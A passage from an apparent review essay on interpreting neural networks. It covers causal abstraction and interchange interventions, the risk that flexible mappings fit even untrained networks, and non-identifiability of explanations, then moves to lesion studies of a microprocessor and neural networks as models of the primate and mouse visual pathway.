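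Most of the assumptions are mild, but the ReLU network violates the second one, because two diamonds and two squares both leave $p_1$ and $p_2$ at 0. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy it if we ignore rounding in the computer. They also tested small networks trained on the pair-comparison task, and found no two inputs with the same activity among 1.28 million. But the smallest distance between sampled inputs fell from about 0.085 at the start to 0.0003 in the third layer, while inputs that differed in at least one of the two comparisons stayed at least 0.015 apart there. So training had nearly erased everything except the comparisons, and the theorem holds as long as the erasure isn't complete. In a brain, noise would probably hide a difference that small, so it is less clear that the theorem applies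 to brains.

### Searching for the mappings

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Geiger and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, writing that Sutter's team found the required operations strikingly hard to identify and could not learn them even with many-layered reversible networks. Their description fits one algorithm in the Sutter paper but not most of the others.

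Sutter and colleagues repeated the distributed alignment search on the pair-comparison task, using a network with three layers of 16 units and objects made of four random numbers each. They mapped the network's activity with either a rotation or a reversible ten-layer neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activity as well as turn it. They tested three algorithms: $M$, one that makes only the first comparison separately, and one that stores the identity of the first object. With rotations, the scores of the first two fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With the more flexible mapping, those two scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the search no longer showed the apparent localization of a variable in the early layers.

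The third algorithm scored about 50%, which is chance, with every kind of mapping. When the researchers fitted the flexible mapping to only 1,000 examples, it memorised them and scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples it never passed 55%. A likely reason is that the distances between objects in the trained network were tiny, which made the objects hard for the mapping to tell apart.

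Untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the mappings often worked anyway. In a small network with random weights, $M$ scored over 80%. The more striking case involves language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The task is to continue sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses its only internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

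Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet Sutter and colleagues found mappings that scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to get the answers right about 3,000 steps into its training, but an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect at every stage, including the beginning. The untrained networks couldn't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the skill. But scores were lower for the two smaller models after training, and in one of five repetitions with the largest model, the researchers found no good mapping even though the trained network could do the task.

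In these experiments nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained networks used. A further experiment removes most of this doubt. The input is three pairs of objects, and $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are true if the first, second and third pairs match. The correct output is

$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R) \;=\; Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } R)$$

The two sides always agree, but they suggest different algorithms. One stores "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$", and the other stores $Q$ and "$P$ or $R$". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to respond to interventions as the first algorithm does and another to respond as the second does. With rotations, each network scored perfectly on its own algorithm in the layer that held the variables, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the flexible mapping, the difference almost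 vanished in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. I find this more worrying than the theorem, because an ordinary search could find a mapping that supported the wrong algorithm.

### Limits on the mapping

The obvious response is to allow only linear mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. A linear mapping is usually too weak to carry out the algorithm itself. It can't turn $M^*$ into $M$, for example. Linear mappings also distinguished the two algorithms for three pairs. That result slightly overstates how well they work, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the two variables in separate groups of units, which guaranteed that a rotation could find them. Networks trained without such guidance may store their variables differently.

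Some networks do store information nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols, and found what they called onion representations. As Geiger and colleagues explain, the direction of a pattern of activity stores which symbol it is, and the pattern's order of magnitude stores the position. Suppose there are two symbols, $a$ and $b$, with one number for each, and the three positions contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list $a, b, a$ then gives 1.01 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. If the last symbol changes to $b$, the numbers become 1 and 0.11. The third digit shows the third symbol, but no weighted sum can pick out one digit of a number. One has to subtract the larger contributions of the earlier positions first. The network can repeat the list, so it must be able to tell the positions apart, and a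 rule that allowed only linear mappings would miss this.

It is unclear how common such codes are. Sutter and colleagues cite several as strong evidence against linearity, including the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. But a linear mapping can pick out the plane that contains the circle, so this example shows only that some variables need more than one dimension. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to store the board non-linearly until researchers found a linear description. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet found a non-linear code for a causal variable in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

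Linear mappings can also be too permissive. Suppose a target adds three numbers in one step, and a separate unit that feeds into nothing holds a copy of the third. We propose a model that adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this subtotal. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the total is 9, and we can recover the missing subtotal as $9 - 4 = 5$, which is a weighted sum of two units. To set the subtotal to 7, we write $7 + 4 = 11$ into the unit for the total. This repeats the translation of $M^*$ into $M$, with the mapping doing the addition. Insisting on rotations would exclude this case, but only because the new variables aren't at right angles to each other, which is unrelated to what is wrong with the model. Even with rotations, Sutter and colleagues sometimes got scores higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the mapping was helping to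 do the task.

Another response is to require natural variables, or to count a state as a variable only if it represents something according to an independent theory of representation. Geiger and colleagues point out that either requirement would have to rest on something other than manipulation and control. It is also hard to say what makes $\mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$ unnatural, since it is one of the simplest functions of two units.

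One useful idea from the theory of representation is that a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries. Geiger and colleagues think that $M^*$ passes this test for the first comparison, because the complicated operations in the table have the right effects on its output. That seems generous, since no part of the intact circuit reads $D_1$. The recurrent network, however, has to read its onion to repeat the list. So, at least in these two cases, use is a more sensible criterion than linearity. But use is difficult to measure, because even in Sutter's construction the network processes the state that the mapping writes into it, and in that sense uses it.

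One could instead measure the complexity of a mapping and require a simple one to score well. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who used probes argued about the same tradeoff for years and never settled it, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Some checked how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported accuracy at each level of complexity.

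But the results on the largest Pythia model suggest that reporting the whole range is worthwhile. The eight-layer mapping fitted at every stage of training, mappings with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later, and the rotation came close to a perfect fit only at the end. As the network learned the task, the mapping needed to do less of the computation. A mapping's complexity is also more informative when compared with the model's. For example, the mapping from $M^*$ performs a single comparison, which is very little computation, but it is one of only three comparisons that make up $M$.

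### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer a permissive notion of running an algorithm and a strict standard for explanation. People have seen a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with untried inputs or after more training. They hardly ever want to explain just a fixed list of responses from one system at one moment, and the task itself may have no sharp boundary. On this proposal, a mapping contributes to a good explanation if it helps to predict behaviour beyond the sample.

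Their example is a child who can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this the way $M$ does, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to judge a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she fails, she doesn't have a general ability to compare, and $M$ was the wrong description of what she had learned.

However, arrows alone would not separate $M$ from $M^*$. If a system codes "up" and "down" as 1 and 0 on the inputs it used for faces, the 16-row table in $M^*$ also gives the right answers. A better test is to add a new shape, so that each object can have three values, and have both circuits learn every new combination separately. Each of $M$'s two comparisons then has nine possible pairs of values, four of which it has already learned, so $M$ has to learn ten new entries. The table in $M^*$ grows from 16 rows to 81, so $M^*$ has to learn 65. A learner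 organised like $M$ should therefore master the larger task after far fewer lessons. Anyone who thought $M^*$ was organised like $M$ would expect it to learn the task faster than it does, even if their mapping scored perfectly on the original 16 inputs.

There is some evidence that the proposal works in practice. In a 2025 study that Geiger and colleagues cite, Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model might be asked whether a price lies between two numbers, in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira, and the currency shouldn't matter to a system with a general method. The variables helped predict the models' success where other prediction methods could fail.

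In a sharper test on Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The mapping no longer scored perfectly on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier perfect score had come from memorisation. On the trained model, the flexible mapping still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.

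Successful predictions of behaviour can't show that $M$ has a system's internal organisation right, because any system that always answers correctly will behave as $M$ does on new inputs, however it is organised. Unlike the example of the child, the test with changed names can provide evidence about organisation, because the researchers kept the mapping fixed and tested internal interventions on the new sentences.

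How new the test inputs are matters a great deal. In the experiment with three pairs, the test objects were random lists of numbers that had not been used to fit the flexible mapping, but the wrong algorithm still passed, so new examples of the same kind were not enough to rule it out. Researchers have to decide which changes a good explanation should hold under, and Geiger and colleagues accept that this depends on the explanation's purpose. They expect the right limits on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and neuroscientists can at least check their limits against the mappings that link one animal's brain to another's.

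### When several explanations pass

Even with strict limits on the mapping, more than one explanation may fit. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't work out which numbers they are. Statisticians say the numbers are not identifiable from the sum. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the term to explanations of networks and examines whether only one explanation ever meets the standards researchers use.

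Its experiments use networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The mappings are much more restricted than Sutter's. Each variable of the explanation corresponds to a group of units, and some levels of activity in the group count as 1 and others as 0.

To explain a network, researchers can find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its units as steps of an algorithm. Or they can start with an algorithm and look for units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Neither method led to a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. With the second method, two different algorithms achieved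 perfect scores, each in more than one place in the network.

The ambiguity comes from the standards, not from ignorance about the target, since the researchers could inspect every connection in these networks. Very small tasks do make it worse. Two binary inputs give only four cases, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs on which a variable could fail. A larger task offers many more chances to fail, but a larger network also contains many more groups of units that might pass, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

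Most of these explanations could still be right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that differ only in place can both be true. If one layer of a network copies a value from the layer before, intervening on either layer has the same effect on the output, and each explanation describes the network at a different step. Different algorithms can also be compatible if one is a coarser description of the other, as when BERT stored two words and, in a coarser description, the relation between them.

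The case of $M$ and $M^*$ is different. Someone who has seen only their inputs and outputs can't yet tell which of them is the target. If she then forces $D_1$ to the opposite value and the output stays the same, she learns that $M$, with $D_1$ as its first comparison, is wrong. A new kind of test can resolve this problem, whereas the other is a fact about the target that no further testing will change. Interchange interventions leave many tests untried, because they give each group of units only values that it would have on some input.

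Even if only one candidate algorithm passes, it may be wrong, because the true algorithm may not have been among those tested. Researchers currently think of candidates by hand, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that there is no systematic way to choose which ones to test.

We could give up the demand for a single explanation and accept any that predicts well or gives us control. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses this option alongside stricter criteria and the use of several complementary tests. Accepting multiple explanations is reasonable if people also state which operations each one covers. Two explanations of a language model might both score 100% on interchange interventions but predict different effects from switching off a certain group of units. An engineer who plans to switch those units off needs to run that experiment, because she can't tell from the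 scores which explanation to trust.

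## Mechanisms without separable parts

The correspondence requirement and the theory of causal abstraction both match a model's variables to parts of its target. But a target may have no suitable parts, at least at the level of detail where the model has them.

In 1962, Herbert Simon described what makes a system easy to divide. He called a system nearly decomposable if its elements fall into groups and interact strongly within a group but weakly between groups. One of his examples is a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every five minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After one hour, the difference between the cubicles has fallen to about 1/4000 of its original value, but the difference between the rooms has shrunk by only 7%. We can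 therefore ignore the other rooms when we study one room over an hour. The other rooms matter over a day, but we need to know only their average temperatures.

Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, because complex systems arise much more easily from stable subassemblies. Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, and any interruption makes whatever he is holding fall apart. His chance of assembling 1,000 parts in one go is about 1 in 23,000, but his chance of finishing a ten-part subassembly is about 90%. This argument gives little reason to expect separable parts in an artificial neural network, since training adjusts all the connections together in small steps rather than assembling the network from finished pieces.

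William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on Simon's idea in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. They argued that scientists who look for a mechanism usually divide what a system does into simpler activities (decomposition) and then assign each activity to a part (localization). This strategy assumes that the system is nearly decomposable. If a part's behavior depends heavily on everything around it, studying the part alone shows little about what it does in the system. Bechtel and Richardson still thought it was sensible to start with this assumption, because scientists can learn from how it fails.

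Finding the part of a system that affects a behaviour explains little unless we also break the computation into steps. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticize many studies of trained networks for stopping once they find such a component, without saying what it does. They compare this with research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but understood each structure's role better only once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation.

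### A circuit in which no part has a fixed role

Suppose three units, A, B and C, can each be on or off, and an output unit takes all three as input at once. The output is on unless A, B and C are all in the same state.

| State of B and C | Output with A off | Output with A on | Effect of switching A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | off | on | turns the output on |
| One on, one off | on | on | none |
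| Both on | on | off | turns the output off |

Each unit's effect depends on the states of the other two. If we average over the four possible states of B and C, switching A on has no effect on the output. An experimenter who tested A only while B and C were off would conclude that A's function is to turn the output on.

We could get the same behaviour from a device with separable parts. One part compares A with B, another compares B with C, and the output is on if either pair differs. This device models the original circuit's output correctly in all eight cases, but nothing in the circuit makes either comparison. We also can't divide the three units into one group for each comparison, because both comparisons involve B.

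With three units this hardly matters, because eight cases are easy to memorise. But if a circuit had 30 units and its output followed no simple pattern, a full table of its behaviour would have more than a billion rows, and describing the units one at a time wouldn't shorten it.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Scientists who fail to find parts in a system may be studying one that has no separable parts, or they may have looked in the wrong way. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a target whose parts we already know, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and run any experiment they liked.

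In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
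| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. But a neuroscientist who found that damage to one brain area abolished only one behaviour might well say that the area was specialised for it, and by the same reasoning some of the 186 transistors would be specialised for Donkey Kong. The lesions did not reveal that the transistors make up simple devices such as adders, or that the chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and carrying it out on numbers held in small stores called registers.

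Other methods did slightly better. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they knew that none of the five they displayed was directly connected with brightness. They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores the results of the chip's calculations, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

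Engineers designed the processor in modules, so the study can't be evidence that the target lacks parts. The methods failed because they divided up the chip and its behaviour in the wrong way. The games differ in their software, which is not part of the chip, so no localization based on dividing the behaviour into games could succeed. Single transistors were also too small a unit, because one transistor's contribution to a sum depends on the numbers being added and on the rest of the adder, much as the effect of A depends on B and C.

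Jonas and Kording suggest several remedies. They say lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the processor repeat a single operation, and that people who already knew about adders could look for one. Brown (2014) had made a similar point with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with faulty video all have damage in the same area of the video card. She learns which area is necessary for video but not how the computer works, which Brown blames on the lack of a theory of the mechanism. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, recommends damaging several elements at once. This would help if, for example, two transistors could each do the other's job, because breaking either one alone would have no effect.

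Defenders of neuroscience can reply that brains differ from computers. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* observes that silencing neurons tends to change behaviour subtly, whereas a computer either runs or crashes. It also describes experiments that stimulate small groups of neurons with a known function, which Jonas and Kording did not imitate. These are good reasons not to judge neuroscience by their study, but they don't justify concluding that a system has no meaningful parts because these methods found none. That inference matters for trained networks, where individual units are often as hard to interpret as transistors.

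### Whether networks represent only as wholes

When a network is the target, we can ask whether a simpler algorithm could match its parts, and when it is the model, whether its parts stand for parts of whatever it models.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) imagine a researcher who uses a straight line to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. The line's slope of 0.77 means that we should expect a pupil who scores one point higher in Portuguese to score 0.77 points higher in mathematics. A three-layer neural network given all the available information about the pupils predicts better, lowering the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. But its weights can't be interpreted this way, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the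 network.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that only the whole network represents the phenomenon. Researchers can still learn from its predictions for different kinds of pupil, but without further assumptions these show only which things go together, not what causes what.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, examines an argument for why the parts would be so hard to interpret. If a network spreads its information completely, every unit helps to represent everything, so changing one weight changes the representation everywhere. A unit's contribution also depends on accidents of training, and would change if the network were trained again or given one more example. We therefore have no good reason to think that an individual unit stands for anything in particular. Duede concludes that scientists have no justification for assuming that networks have meaningful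 parts, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they lack them. He also concludes that scientists should treat networks as highly idealized models.

Duede uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, to illustrate how a change in one place can have effects everywhere. But the same example shows why it doesn't follow that only the whole can represent. The signal 4, 2, 4, 2, for example, is the sum of a constant signal, 3, 3, 3, 3, and an alternating one, 1, −1, 1, −1. Both contribute to every number, so no single position stands for either. Yet we can recover the 3 by taking the average and the 1 by halving the difference between neighbours, and we can remove the alternating signal without changing the constant one. Information in a network can likewise involve every unit and still be separable.

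Chance differences in training don't show much either. A program may store a number at a different place in memory each time it runs, but on each run it stores the number in some particular place.

So the argument counts against interpreting single units, but not combinations of units. An example that Freiesleben and colleagues borrow, of a unit that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, also counts against interpreting single units. In the networks that learned to compare pairs of objects, a rotation found separate variables for the two comparisons, and interventions on these variables had the predicted effect every time. Freiesleben and colleagues object that changing the elements that seem to stand for a concept often doesn't have the expected effect, but an interchange intervention tests whether it does.

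Duede could accept this result and keep his conclusion, because the researchers chose a task whose variables they knew. They showed that these variables had a role inside the network, which is different from showing that a network's parts match an unfamiliar mechanism in nature. Duede criticises a study of a network that predicts how much energy materials absorb or release when they form. The network's early layers seemed to group the chemical elements sensibly, and the researchers in that study took this as a sign that it had learned some chemistry. His criticism seems fair, because a grouping that makes sense to a chemist may have nothing to do with how the network reaches its predictions, or with why materials have the energies they do.

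### Different models for different inputs

A single network can be easy to divide at one stage of its processing and hard to divide at another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. They used interchange interventions to test what each of its 12 layers stored. For example, if a layer stores the subtotal $X + Y$, inserting the subtotal from $3 + 9 + 7$ while the network computes $4 + 2 + 8$ should change the answer from 14 to 20.

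Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, which is not surprising, since the numbers enter the network as separate symbols. By layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, every model that described any of the steps of the calculation was only partly accurate.

They propose combining several simple models and treating the network as being in different computational states on different inputs. The network might add $X$ and $Y$ first on some inputs and still hold $Z$ separately on others. They test each candidate model on every pair of inputs, collect the largest group of inputs they can find on which one model reaches a required accuracy, and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs left at the end to a trivial model that stores only the total, which fits every layer perfectly because it has no intermediate steps.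 The strength of a combined model is the proportion of inputs that don't need the trivial model.

In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was high. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)", with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect accuracy in layer 10, the single models in one comparison covered half of the inputs or fewer, and their combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. But when they required only 80% accuracy, all the models, single or combined, covered every input, so an accuracy of 80% is very little evidence about which model is right.

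A patchwork like this can be a good explanation. For the network that uses a lookup table only when the first shape is a star, a patchwork of $M$ and the table is exactly right, whereas $M$ alone is wrong in that case.

Dividing the inputs is risky because it also removes tests. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 ways to choose one as the base and another as the source. Pîslar and colleagues score each model only on pairs within its own group, so ten equal groups would leave 99,000 tests. If each input had its own group, no tests would remain. Their combinations are much less extreme than this, but a gain in accuracy from adding groups still comes partly from running fewer tests.

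A patchwork stops being an explanation when the only reason to assign an input to a model is that the model fits it. The network with the star has a rule that determines which model applies to an input we haven't tried. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their idea with a rule of this kind, based on the size of $X$, but their procedure produces a list of inputs, and they don't report testing it on held-out inputs. If the network really switches between states, something in its activity should control the switching, and researchers should be able to intervene on it. If nothing in its activity does, the list may show only which model fits each input, rather than a switch inside the network.

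Partial accuracy may arise without switching, because a network could use several methods at once on the same input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found evidence of this in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their texts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied activity from the second text into the first, just before the network retrieved its answer. If the activity carried Ann's position, which is second in the list, the answer should become "jam", because Joe is second in the first text. If it carried Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it carried a pointer to the answer itself, "pie".

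Position, the name and the pointer all influenced the answer. In lists of 20 people, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in one of the smaller models, and the name and the pointer mattered more. A causal model that combined the three influences reached 95% agreement with the probabilities the networks gave to possible next words.

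The experiment replaced all of one layer's activity at the last word, so it separates three influences on the answer without showing that each has its own part of the network. But the influences vary with position in a regular way, so the combined model also applies to texts that the researchers did not use in building it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model still worked on much longer passages, with other text between the statements about who loves what.

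## Neural networks as models of the visual brain

In vision research, the trained network is usually the model and the target is a brain, often the ventral visual pathway, a series of cortical areas in humans and monkeys that supports object recognition. Signals from the eyes reach V1, where cells respond to edges and stripes. They then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity carries information about an object's identity, position, size and pose. The network is typically convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every location in an image. Engineers train it to name objects in photographs without using brain data, yet its units help predict how neurons respond to images. Its later layers best predict responses in areas further along the pathway.

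Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that such a network can be a mechanistic explanation of object recognition. They accept the spirit of 3M but think critics apply it at the wrong level of detail for explaining how a monkey recognises an object at a glance. Their revised requirement, 3M++, adds that the model must perform the task and must map onto a brain the way one animal's brain maps onto another's.

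### A model that does the task

To meet the condition on performance, a model has to be what Cao and Yamins call a predictively adequate runnable abstraction. Such a model takes the same kind of input as the animal and produces the behaviour in question, even when the input is new. A table of recorded responses fails because it has no entry for a new image. A diagram with one variable for each brain area also fails, because it can't process an array of pixels. Modellers may therefore have to keep more detail than they expected.

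The networks keep the firing rates of neurons and leave out almost everything else about them:

$$n_i(x) = N\Big[\sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j(x) + b\Big]$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ in response to image $x$, the sum runs over the neurons that feed into neuron $i$, $a_{ji}$ is the strength of each connection, and $b$ is a constant. $N$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that gives 0 below a threshold. Cao and Yamins point out that experimenters who record only firing rates have already made the same abstraction. They don't claim it is fully accurate, and they would let modellers replace it if physiologists found a better description of single neurons.

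Cao and Yamins cite evidence that having to work from pixels makes a model more like the brain. An "ideal observer", which has perfect information about each object's category, solves the task by definition but can't run on images. It predicts IT neurons' responses much less well than the network does. Some of the network's advantage might come from having more features to fit to the data, but its layers also match the pathway in the right order.

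Many models run well but explain nothing about the inside of their target. Cao and Yamins mention neural networks that predict how proteins fold. The layers of these networks don't correspond to anything in a cell. Cao and Yamins also describe an example from neuroscience, a seven-layer network that reproduces how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs. The seven layers don't stand for seven parts of the neuron connected in series. If we ignored every detail that doesn't correspond to the neuron, only a single box would remain, and it can't run.

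### Treating the network as another monkey

No two brains are wired identically. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. If we required each unit of a model to match one neuron, then by the same standard two monkeys wouldn't have the same mechanism for recognising objects. Cao and Yamins therefore propose identifying the kind of mapping that links corresponding areas of two animals, and allowing the same kind between a network and an animal.

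For areas such as V4 and IT, they suggest linear maps. Each neuron in the target animal $T$ should respond like a weighted sum of neurons in the source animal $S$, with the same weights for every image:

$$n_i^T(x) = \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^S(x)$$

When two monkeys' visual systems are compared by linear mapping, a neuron's only counterpart in the other monkey is a weighted sum of that monkey's neurons. We test a network the same way, with its units in place of the other monkey's neurons. A critic may feel that a weighted sum of many units is too artificial to be the counterpart of a real neuron, but the same objection would apply to the comparison between monkeys.

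The population of animals thus sets the kind of limit on mappings that was hard to justify for trained networks. This limit excludes, for instance, a network that does the whole task with one enormous hidden layer. Such a network can approximate any deeper one, but mapping its single layer onto a series of smaller ones is nothing like mapping one monkey's brain onto another's.

Cao and Yamins give three reasons for choosing linear maps:

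- Each stage of the pathway adds a nonlinear step, so no linear map should be able to turn V4 into IT. Linear maps therefore keep the stages apart.
- If researchers read information from an area by taking weighted sums, a reversible linear map doesn't change how well they can do any task with it. Cao and Yamins say that this is essentially the largest class of maps with that property.
- Up to a linear map, V4 in one monkey is much more like V4 in another than like IT in the same monkey.

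They admit that nobody had enough data to show that corresponding areas are related linearly, and they suspect that the class of linear maps is too loose. A large share of the cells in some parts of IT respond mainly to faces. A linear map could turn a population in which a tenth of the cells prefer faces into one in which half of them do, and monkeys don't seem to differ from one another in this way. In V1, a weighted sum of edge detectors may not be an edge detector.

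One monkey's neural responses don't perfectly predict another's, so Cao and Yamins judge a network against the best score another monkey could achieve. In published work, networks predicted IT responses with a correlation of about 0.7, and an unpublished estimate put the correlation between monkeys at about 0.8. Cao and Yamins report a corrected correlation of 0.93, which would account for 87% of the variance, but dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives only 0.875, or 77% of the variance. On either figure, the networks are good but incomplete models, and Cao and Yamins think closing the gap will probably require feedback connections.

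### Measuring the map between animals

Thobani, Cao, Yamins and their colleagues have since tried to measure the right class of maps. They define it as the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They began with artificial animals, which were several copies of a network that models the mouse visual cortex, each trained from a different random starting point.

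Linear maps between these copies did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the nonlinear function at the end of each unit. Before this function was applied, a linear map related the copies almost perfectly. The fit worsened afterward, then improved again at the next layer.

Units in two networks can have linearly related inputs without having linearly related outputs. Suppose that two units in one network receive total inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, that a unit in another network receives $z_1 + z_2$, and that every unit outputs $e$ to the power of its input. The third unit's output is then $e^{z_1 + z_2}$, the product of the other two outputs, which no weighted sum of them can reproduce. We can recover it by taking the logarithms of the first two outputs, adding them and applying the exponential again. Thobani and colleagues built a mapping with the same three steps for the activation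 function their networks used. It predicted responses much better than linear maps did, and an unrestricted seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do much better.

A good map also has to tell different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this with a score for each area in each animal:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to all other areas. A very strict map might make everything look different, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$, for a score of 0.22. A very flexible map might give $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.4$, for a score of 0.63, and one in between might give 0.2 and 0.8, for a score of 0.75. The simulations had this pattern. Matching individual units scored poorly because it gave high dissimilarity even for the same layer in two copies, and the seven-layer map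 did worse than the three-step one because it made different layers look alike.

In recordings from six brain areas of 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli, unit-by-unit matching again predicted worst. Linear maps did better, and an approximate version of the three-step map did better still. With human brain scans, linear maps were best and the three-step map was about as good. Thobani and colleagues suggest that scans may be too coarse to reveal the effect of the nonlinear function. Linearity was a reasonable first guess, but the mouse data suggest that it needs correcting.

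They also argue that the comparison should run in both directions. Suppose half of a network's units match neurons in the brain and the other half respond to things the brain ignores. We could predict every neuron from the network, but not all of the network's units from the brain. Thobani and colleagues found that several networks got similar scores when used to predict human brain scans. When they predicted the networks from the scans, the scores differed strongly and were highest for a network whose training had also constrained how its units were arranged in space. A low score in this direction is harder to interpret when researchers have recorded from only a few neurons, since a unit's counterpart may be among those they missed.

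All of this concerns how the parts of a system respond to images, which is only part of what 3M requires. Suppose we change circuit $M^*$ so that its output unit reads the four inputs directly through the 16-row table, and its middle layer contains two idle units, one for each comparison. Every unit now has the same value as its counterpart in $M$ on all 16 inputs, so even the strictest map gives a perfect score in both directions. Yet intervening on the first-pair unit can change the output of $M$ but not that of $M^*$. Being able to distinguish V1 from V4 by their responses therefore doesn't mean we can distinguish a correct mechanism from an incorrect one that produces the same responses.

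Cao and Yamins can reply that neuroscientists know more about the brain than how it responds. For example, V4 provides most of the cortical input to IT, so it probably contributes to IT's responses. This is a good reason to trust the order of the stages, but it gives less support to any particular account of what V4 cells contribute.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Another common method, representational similarity analysis, compares which images a brain and a network represent similarly. Researchers show both systems the same images and record the pattern of activity that each image produces. For each system, they calculate how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of images and put the results in a square table. They then measure how well the two tables correlate. Because they compare only the tables, they don't need to fit a map between the systems' units, and the two systems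 can have different numbers of units.

Researchers have to choose how to measure dissimilarity. Suppose three units respond to an orange with the activities 1, 2, 3, to a pear with 2, 4, 6, and to a lemon with 3, 2, 1. Researchers can subtract the correlation between two patterns from 1, or they can use Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between the patterns when plotted as points in space.

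| Pair | 1 − correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and pear | 0 | 3.7 |
| Orange and lemon | 2 | 2.8 |
| Pear and lemon | 2 | 5.5 |

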